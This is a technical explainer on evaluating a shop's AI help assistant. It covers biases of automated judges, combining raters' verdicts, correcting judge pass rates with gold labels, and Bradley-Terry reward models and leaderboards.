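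The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge may not follow this instruction, so the program also runs the comparison again with the order swapped. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, that answer wins. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, the verdicts contradict each other and the program records a tie.

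To score a single answer, the program asks for a number instead. It can use the number that the judge writes, or it can look at the probability the judge gives to each possible digit and take the average, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *REAL*:

score = Σ *k* × P(*k*)

If the judge gives a 60% probability to 4 and a 40% probability to 5, the score is 4.4. This preserves small differences that rounding to a whole number would hide.

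*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a student help assistant much like the shop's. GPT-5.4 graded its answers from 0 to 2, using the same rubric as the human raters, three worked examples and the policy passages that the assistant had retrieved. The judge's kappa with the human raters was 0.40 on whether the answers stuck to those passages, but only 0.14 on whether they were correct. The judge also scored correctness higher, averaging 1.44 against the humans' 1.24. One likely reason is that the assistant sometimes retrieved the wrong passages, and a judge given only those passages has no way to detect that an answer faithful to them is wrong.

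### The main errors of automated judges

Position bias varies greatly between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Rerunning a judge on the same pair in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across such reruns because it repeated the same bias.

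*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results with four older families of open models. Swapping the order of each pair reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half, so these judges were often choosing by position. Counting reversed verdicts as ties removes the bias but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

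The evidence on length is less clear. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models each ranked eight answers to each of 620 questions from doctors, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. This may not be bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. A better test changes the length without changing the content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used answers padded with filler and answers with useful parts cut off. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer to the cut one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also marked down the filler, while the others tended to favour length regardless of content. The shop should therefore test its own judge with padded answers.

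Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Ansari and colleagues hid the names of the models and compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of it. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. The difference was 2.94 places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Revealing the names reduced the average only slightly, and removing the rubric made little difference. The doctors' review was unfinished, so the study doesn't show which rankings were closest to expert opinion.

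Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so counting how often a judge picks its own answer would have been misleading.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar effect even though no model judged its own text. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Familiarity may explain much of this, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of the three models whose answers it analysed. If both versions of the shop's assistant use the same model family, the bias should mostly cancel out. It matters more when the shop is choosing between suppliers, in which case the shop could use a panel of judges from different families.

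Judges also struggle with questions that they couldn't answer themselves. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without a reference answer as a solver. It works out its own answer and approves the candidate if the two match. Suppose the judge finds the right answer with probability *c*, and there are *k* possible answers. It then approves a correct candidate with probability *c*. It approves a wrong one only if it happens to make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if mistakes are spread evenly. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

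½ × [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)].

On five-option research mathematics questions, a Claude Sonnet judge could solve 27%, so the formula gives 0.54, barely better than a coin flip, and the measured value was 0.49. On factual questions with free-text answers, the judge could solve 57%, the formula gives 0.78, and the measured value was 0.735. The formula is best read as an upper limit because models often make the same mistakes. One of the five comparisons exceeded it, possibly because that test mixed easy and hard questions. This weakness may also partly explain why judges miss corrections prompted by user feedback.

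The limit doesn't apply when the judge has evidence to check against. An automated judge can't work out a shop's return policy by reasoning, but it can read the policy page. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges scored between 0.19 and 0.22 without the source text and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it, on a measure (F1) that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The improvement is large, but the scores are still far from the maximum of 1.

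Reference answers cause trouble when they are wrong or conflict with what the judge learned in training. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately wrong reference solution gave some correct student answers almost no marks. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that judges can also fail to follow the reference on short factual questions. They replaced the reference with a false answer and asked the judges to grade against it. GPT-4o often relied on what it had learned in training instead, and its accuracy at following the reference fell by up to 49 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points. A small shop's return policy probably won't cause such a conflict, because few models will have memorised it, but a recent change in consumer law might.

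### Agreement with which humans?

Developers often justify an automated judge by reporting how well it agrees with humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that this agreement can depend heavily on which humans the judge is compared with. The study used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. When Qwen2.5-32B rated the same summaries, its scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

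One crowdworker's ratings correlated 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so carelessness does not explain the judge's low correlation with the crowdworkers. The judge was not too weak either, since the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than it did. Across six sizes of the same model, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

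The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, but not detectably on which system had written it, so they were useless for choosing between systems. Both groups would have passed a check of whether raters agree with one another.

Narayanan couldn't identify the cause. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which may have brought their ratings closer together. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks. Still, anyone who claims "agreement with humans" has to say who the humans were, what they saw and what question they answered. If the shop cares about correct refund advice, it should compare its judge with refund specialists who have the policy in front of them.

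What evaluators are asked to judge matters as much as who they are. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth for agreement with human preferences but twentieth on questions with objectively correct answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that when several ratings are defensible, forcing the human labels into a single right answer could lead developers to select judges that performed up to 34% worse than those chosen by better methods.

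For the shop's help assistant, the sources of judgement compare roughly as follows:

| Source | Can detect | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An answer that ignores her question or contradicts her own experience | A false promise of a refund, until the shop refuses it |
| Evaluator chatting with the assistant | Misunderstood follow-ups and confusing replies | Problems that only real customers bring |
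| Evaluator reading conversations with the policy at hand | A false return rule or a missing fee | What the customer meant but didn't write, and rare errors outside the sample |
| Check against the order system | A wrong delivery date or a refund that the assistant never entered | Errors in the record, and true statements that don't answer the question |
| Automated judge without the policy page | Rambling, off-topic or self-contradictory answers | A plausible but false return rule |
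| Automated judge with the policy page | An answer that contradicts the page | An outdated or irrelevant page |

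## Combining several raters into one verdict

Three people check the same answer about opened headphones. Two mark it correct and one marks it wrong, but the shop needs a single verdict to store with the answer. Voting methods are meant for this task. The shop also wants to know what share of the day's answers were correct, and a small set of expert labels helps estimate that.

### Majority vote

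The simplest rule is to take the label that most raters chose. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on an answer doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

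Condorcet showed in 1785 that if raters choose between two labels, err independently and do better than chance, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. For example, three raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35% of the time.

If nine raters are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time too. Majority vote also gives careless and careful raters equal weight, which a method from 1979 tries to fix.

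### The Dawid–Skene method

To learn which raters are reliable, the shop needs the true labels, and to find the true labels, it needs to know which raters are reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979) met this problem in medical records, where the patient's true answer was unavailable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they estimate both things together:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
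2. Treat the guesses as true and draw up an error table for each rater, showing how often she gives each label when the truth is "correct" and when it is "wrong".
3. Use the tables to re-estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*DAiSEE* (2016) used this loop to combine labels of how bored or engaged people looked in video clips. *SURF* (2020) builds on the loop to combine corrections from the end users of a deployed classifier. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) is for yes-or-no verdicts from language models and starts from random error rates instead of a majority vote.

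Step 3 uses this formula, given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026):

P(true label is *k*) ∝ (share of items with label *k*) × P(rater 1's verdict | *k*) × P(rater 2's verdict | *k*) × …

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each compare 1,000 pairs of draft replies and pick the better draft in each pair. The drafts appear in random order, and each rater is equally likely to err in either direction, so a single error rate can replace each rater's table. All three agree on 470 pairs. Cleo disagrees with the other two on 210, Ben on another 210 and Ada on 110.

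Majority vote counts the odd one out as wrong, so the first error rates are 11% for Ada and 21% for each of the others. On the 110 pairs where Ada stands alone, there are two possibilities:

- Ada is right and the others are wrong: 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039
- Ada is wrong and the others are right: 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069

The chance that Ada is right is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069) = 36%. The method now counts each of these pairs as 64% of an error by Ada and 36% of an error by each of the others. After the same calculation for the remaining pairs, the error rates become 12.0% for Ada and 25.4% for Ben and Cleo. In the next round, Ada's chance of being right when she disagrees with both of the others rises to 46%. In the third round it passes 50%, and the method starts choosing her rating over theirs.

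After many more rounds, the error rates settle at 5% for Ada and 30% for the others. If those are the true rates, majority vote picks the better draft 88.9% of the time and Dawid–Skene 95%. The program had no prior information about which rater was the expert. Its estimated error rate for Ada is lower because she agreed with each of the others on 680 pairs, while they agreed with each other on only 580.

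GLAD, a later method, also accounts for some items being harder than others. It gives each rater an ability *α* and each item an easiness *β*, and models the chance that the rater labels the item correctly as 1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*)). When *β* is close to zero, even the best rater has only about a 50% chance of being right.

### When raters share their mistakes

Dawid–Skene treats agreement between raters as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable only if they have no other reason to agree. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the method's key assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's verdict carries no information about another's.

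Now suppose that Ben and Cleo are automated judges running on the same model. They always give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. Ada is still right 95% of the time, and her errors are independent of theirs, so she disagrees with both of them on 320 of the 1,000 pairs. Measured against the majority vote, Ben and Cleo have an error rate of zero and Ada has one of 32%. In the next round, Ben and Cleo's apparently perfect record outweighs any disagreement from Ada, so the verdicts stay the same and the loop stops. The method ranks the best rater last, and its verdicts are right 70% of the time instead of 95%. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help, because the wrong error rates fit the data perfectly.

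Real judges overlap less than this. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for survey samples converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of raters and *ρ* is the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average of *n* errors has variance σ²/*n* when the errors are independent and σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* when they are correlated. The effective number of votes is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance.

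Nine judges with a correlation *ρ* of 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.3.

### Panels of nine and 32 judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine language models acting as judges, drawn from seven families and including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the correlation, it used the phi coefficient, which is ordinary correlation applied to right-or-wrong data, averaged over all 36 pairs of judges.

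The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and for RewardBench the better of two chatbot answers. The first three datasets come with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
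|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench, the best single judge beat every combination. On MNLI, the panel's lead over the best judge was too small to be meaningful, and Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. Kohli's explanation is that the method can misestimate error rates when judges are highly correlated, as it did with the two copied judges above.

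A team needs human labels to find the best judge before switching to it. It also has to use labels from its own task, because the best judge can differ between tasks. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI, for example, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous labels. This is the most worrying result for teams that store unanimous verdicts without review.

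Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem of correlated errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with the best judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

"Two votes out of nine" somewhat exaggerates the problem. Ambiguous items cause many raters to err at once, even when the raters are unconnected. When Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels at random for each item, those ten counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That range is a fairer benchmark for the judges than nine. The judges still fell well short of it, and on the 179 MNLI items where people mostly agreed, they reached only 2.67 effective votes.

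Larger panels and newer models have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. By Kish's formula, the whole panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

Li and colleagues also asked how well a panel reproduces the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel whose votes split the same way preserves the disagreement that a single verdict would hide. The researchers measured the distance between the panel's split and the human one, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average. The panel matched 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would match only about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

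Replacing judges on a panel helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and the seven most accurate judges on each of four datasets. They then replaced one or two judges per panel, choosing the swap that made the judges' deviations from human opinion most varied without lowering accuracy. Accuracy rose in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and each panel was worth 11% to 33% more human labels than before. The swaps removed judges ranked among the six most accurate and added judges ranked 15th or lower, so the strongest judges seem to largely duplicate one another. But the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

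### Weighting judges by reliability

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) looks for better weights, again without human labels. It is designed for rating scales, where Dawid–Skene needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 separate probabilities for each judge, because it ignores the fact that 4 lies between 3 and 5. AGORA uses the order of the scale and needs only five numbers per judge:

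P(rating is *k* or higher) = σ(*α* × quality − *β*ₖ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The judge's reliability, *α*, measures how sharply its ratings rise with the quality of the item, and the four thresholds *β*ₖ describe how strict it is. Like Dawid–Skene, the method alternates between estimating the items' quality and the judges' reliability and strictness. A judge's weight grows with *α*², so one that rates at random has almost no influence.

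Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten models and compared the combined scores with human ratings. On 50 of the SummEval summaries, AGORA's average correlation with the expert ratings was 0.545, compared with 0.518 for a plain average and 0.514 for Dawid–Skene. On all 1,600 summaries, the correlation was 0.568 for AGORA, 0.543 for the plain average and 0.561 for Dawid–Skene. AGORA also had the highest correlation on chatbot replies and translations, though on the full translation set it beat the plain average by only 0.005.

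These gains are small but consistent, whereas weighting by accuracy improved Kohli's results by at most 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that Kohli's judges had similar error rates on MNLI, from 28% to 36%, so weighting them differently could make little difference. Ahn proves that the advantage over a plain average grows as the judges differ more in reliability.

AGORA also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Ahn checked panels with two models from the same family and found that AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of them. But a plain average contains any bias the judges share, so beating it doesn't show that AGORA removes that bias. If four of five judges overrate long answers, AGORA will tend to treat their agreement as a sign of reliability and give less weight to the judge that doesn't overrate them. Ahn acknowledges that the combined score inherits biases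 that all the judges share.

### Correcting a judge with a gold set

If all the judges make the same error, no weighting of them will reveal it. The team running the system needs a gold set, a sample of outputs that people have carefully labelled, to measure the error of cheaper judgements.

Suppose an automated judge grades all 10,000 of a day's answers and passes 84% of them. Refund specialists check 400 answers that the judge has also graded:

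| | Specialists pass | Specialists fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 285 | 45 | 330 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The judge is too lenient, and there are two standard ways to correct its 84%.

**Subtracting the average error.** Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and define the judge's error on an answer as its verdict minus the specialists' verdict. On average,

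true pass rate = judge's pass rate − judge's average error.

The shop estimates the first term on the right from all 10,000 answers and the second from the 400. The judge passed 330 of the 400 and the specialists 300, so the average error is 30/400, or 7.5 percentage points. The corrected rate is 84% − 7.5% = 76.5%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

**Correcting by sensitivity and specificity.** Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 285/300 = 95%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 55/100 = 55%, so it passes the other 45%. If the true pass rate is *θ*, the judge's passes consist of 95% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones:

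0.84 = 0.95*θ* + 0.45(1 − *θ*) = 0.45 + 0.50*θ*

This gives *θ* = 0.39/0.50 = 78%. The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, is

*θ* = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The two results differ because the judge passed 84% of all the answers but only 82.5% of the gold set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that both methods can be written in the same form:

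estimate = specialists' pass rate on the gold set + *λ* × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the gold set)

Subtracting the average error means setting *λ* to 1, so the gap of 1.5 points adds 1.5 points to the specialists' 75%. The second method sets *λ* to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 2 here. This judge's pass rate rises by only half a point when the true pass rate rises by one point, so the method treats a gap of 1.5 points as a real difference of 3.

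### Which correction to use

If the 400 answers are a random sample of the same day's answers, any gap between the judge's pass rate on the sample and its overall pass rate is due to chance. With a sample of that size, the gap would be 1.5 points or more about four times in ten. Using *λ* to double it would mostly double the noise, so subtracting the average error is the better choice.

A refined version called PPI++ chooses the *λ* that gives the most precise estimate, which is about 0.65 in this case. The margins of error below follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026):

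| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' 400 labels alone | 75.0% | ±4.2 |
| Subtracting the average error | 76.5% | ±3.8 |
| PPI++ | 76.0% | ±3.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 78.0% | ±5.9 |

The judge's 10,000 verdicts improve the precision only about as much as 180 more specialist labels would. If the shop used the sensitivity and specificity method, it would do better to ignore the judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

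Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They kept 10% of the votes as a gold set, about 40 to 50 per comparison, and calculated intervals that should contain the true win rate 90% of the time. With uncorrected judge scores, some of these intervals never contained the true rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The intervals based on sensitivity and specificity always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they were almost useless.

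The sensitivity and specificity method is the better choice when the gold set has a different mix of good and bad answers from current traffic. Suppose the assistant improves until 85% of its answers are correct, and the judge still passes 95% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. The judge's pass rate rises to 87.5%. If the shop subtracts the old error of 7.5 points, it gets 80%, which is 5 points too low because the judge now has fewer wrong answers to pass by mistake. The sensitivity and specificity formula gives the correct 85%. The same problem arises if the shop deliberately fills its gold set with failures. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only the sensitivity and specificity method stayed unbiased when the gold set's true pass rate differed from that of the answers under evaluation.

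But a new version may also make mistakes that the judge is more likely to miss, and then the old sensitivity and specificity are wrong too. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Both automated judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected results put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and neither margin of error included zero. PPI++, with separate gold labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

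The safest choice for the shop is therefore to have specialists label a fresh random sample from each version and use PPI++. If the shop has to reuse old labels, it should prefer sensitivity and specificity, and only with a judge good at recognising both correct and wrong answers. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The closer it is to 0, the less the corrected figures can be trusted.

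All these corrections apply only to the overall rate. In the gold set, about one in seven answers the judge passed is wrong, but the corrected total doesn't show which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

### A test in production

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), by a researcher at Amazon, describes a case in which a company checked the corrected scores against customer behavior. The paper compares three versions of a production search system by the share of top results that are relevant. Experts produced 100 labels in two hours, and a language model produced 8,400. The corrected scores ranked one new version first, another second and the existing system last. An A/B test confirmed the ranking, and the top-ranked version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the click-through rate by 5.71%.

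The uncorrected scores couldn't distinguish the three versions. Divekar attributes this to the judge inflating all of them by similar amounts. That explanation is incomplete, because raising every score equally would leave the differences unchanged. The judge may also have compressed the differences, as the shop's judge does when it scores a real one-point gain as half a point. The result is encouraging, but a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six.

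Divekar's benchmark test shows more clearly how much the judge's labels help. With 30 human-labelled shopping queries, the standard error of the relevance score was 4.45. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, which cost $946, reduced it to 3.50, about the same as adding 18 or 19 human-labelled queries. Most of that money was unnecessary, because 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same precision. A cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, brought the standard error down to 3.86 for $79.

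## Turning verdicts and preferences into a training reward

A corrected pass rate measures how well the shop's assistant does overall, but reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer, including answers that nobody has judged. Most of the shop's evidence consists of choices rather than scores. Evaluators have picked the better of two drafts, and customers have either pressed a button or not. Two closely related formulas turn these choices into a reward.

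### From comparisons to scores

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed giving each competitor a positive number, its strength, so that

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

A competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 2 in 60% of their contests. The formula is easier to use with a score *s*, the natural logarithm of the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives

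P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero means an even contest, and a 60% win rate means a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The Elo scale used in chess has the same curve but multiplies the difference by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 Elo points.

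The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C with the same odds, then A must beat C with odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. This assumption lets the model rank assistants that were never compared directly. Suppose a new assistant, M, beats the shop's old one in 60% of comparisons, and another, N, has been compared only with M and wins half the time. N has a lower win rate than M but the same score, because its opponent was stronger.

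A program starts with guessed scores and adjusts them until they make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by 1 − P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to the actual result, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected win does. If one competitor wins 60 of 100 votes against another, the upward and downward adjustments cancel out when the scores give it a 60% chance of winning.

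### Training a reward model

A leaderboard needs one score per system, but a reward model has to score any answer to any question. A neural network, *r*, therefore replaces the list of scores. Developers usually start from a language model and swap the part that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number. The network scores both answers in each pair, and training reduces

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer)).

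This is the Bradley–Terry calculation again, since the loss is low when the network gives the evaluator's choice a high probability. If the network scores the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the push on the scores is 2.7 times as strong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The network therefore learns which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough to send.

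More votes help, though with diminishing returns. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes between pairs of AI-generated images. They saved copies during training and used each one to train the same image generator. An automated judge preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 53.7% of the time when the reward model had been trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them.

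Training on a yes/no signal, such as a thumbs-up or a passed check, doesn't require pairs of answers. The network's score is converted to a probability, *p* = σ(*r*), and the loss, called cross-entropy, is −log *p* when the signal is yes and −log(1 − *p*) when it is no. This is equivalent to comparing each answer with a fixed alternative whose score is zero, so the score now has an absolute meaning. That meaning depends on the signal; a network trained on thumbs-up clicks, for example, predicts how likely a user is to click thumbs-up.

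### The Arena leaderboard

The best-known public use of Bradley–Terry is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models from the votes. LMArena's package of ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example ranking of models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1,061. This 63-point gap means voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only 59% of the time.

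One of the code's two corrections to the basic method is reweighting, which is meant to treat models with few contests fairly. Arena shows some models more often than others, and because voters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a model's score depends somewhat on which opponents it met.

The other is style control, which adds features such as the answers' length to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B) + *γ* × difference in length)

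Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, a log-odds difference of 0.405, and A's answers are usually longer. If the extra length accounts for 0.2 of that difference, A would win about 55% of contests between answers of equal length. But if A's longer answers are more complete, this correction underrates A.

Neither correction accounts for unpublished scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several private variants of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, but they tested the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between.

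Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Variants that really differ offer a larger advantage. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. (The paper's simulation of this advantage is hard to use, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives 50 points for 20.)

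Arena still lets companies test private variants. Under its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company can withdraw an unreleased model, but tests of public models run to completion. A model tested privately before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes come in. New votes should correct for a lucky score, but they don't stop a company from choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. According to the rules, reweighting also keeps the scores "unbiased" however often each model appears. That may be true of the votes Arena counts, but reweighting can't restore withdrawn results.

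Companies can also train models specifically to do well on a test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data with and without Arena conversations. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, was 23.5% without the conversations and 49.9% when they made up 70% of the data. Performance on other tasks improved little.

Votes may be dishonest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time and then always vote for a favourite. In an offline simulation without defences, roughly a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking. Arena already had bot protection and limits on voting rates, and its developers worked with the researchers to add further checks, such as logins.

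Removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes could change which model came first, even if those votes were honest. They would have to be the most influential votes, so this doesn't mean the whole ranking is arbitrary. But first place is weak evidence that a model is better than the one in second.

Even a precise ranking would measure only what voters notice. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 image generators included everything that long, detailed requests asked for. Recraft V4 came 4th on this test and Hunyuan Image 3.0 came 10th, although they were 29th and 15th respectively on Arena's image leaderboard. Arena can help the shop narrow down its choice of supplier, but refund specialists still need to compare the candidates on questions from the shop's own customers.

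### When users want different things

A single score per answer also hides disagreement among users. Suppose the shop can give its assistant a jokey style or a plain one. 51% of customers slightly prefer the jokes, and the other 49% strongly dislike them. Asked to rate each style out of 10, they would answer as follows:

| | The 51% | The 49% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokey style | 7 | 1 | 4.1 |
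| Plain style | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Each group gets its favourite | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

The jokes win a vote between the two, but their Bradley–Terry score is only 0.04 higher, or 7 Elo points. Training can still turn that narrow lead into a uniform policy, because if a procedure always picks the higher-scoring answer, everyone gets jokes.

Disagreement can also produce preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent. If three equal groups of customers rank three styles in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the formula gives all three styles the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every contest.

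There are several proposals for dealing with divided preferences, and each would treat the shop's customers differently.

- **Ask how strongly people feel.** The plain style wins on average ratings. But some people rate more strictly than others, and anyone who knows how the shop uses the ratings can exaggerate.
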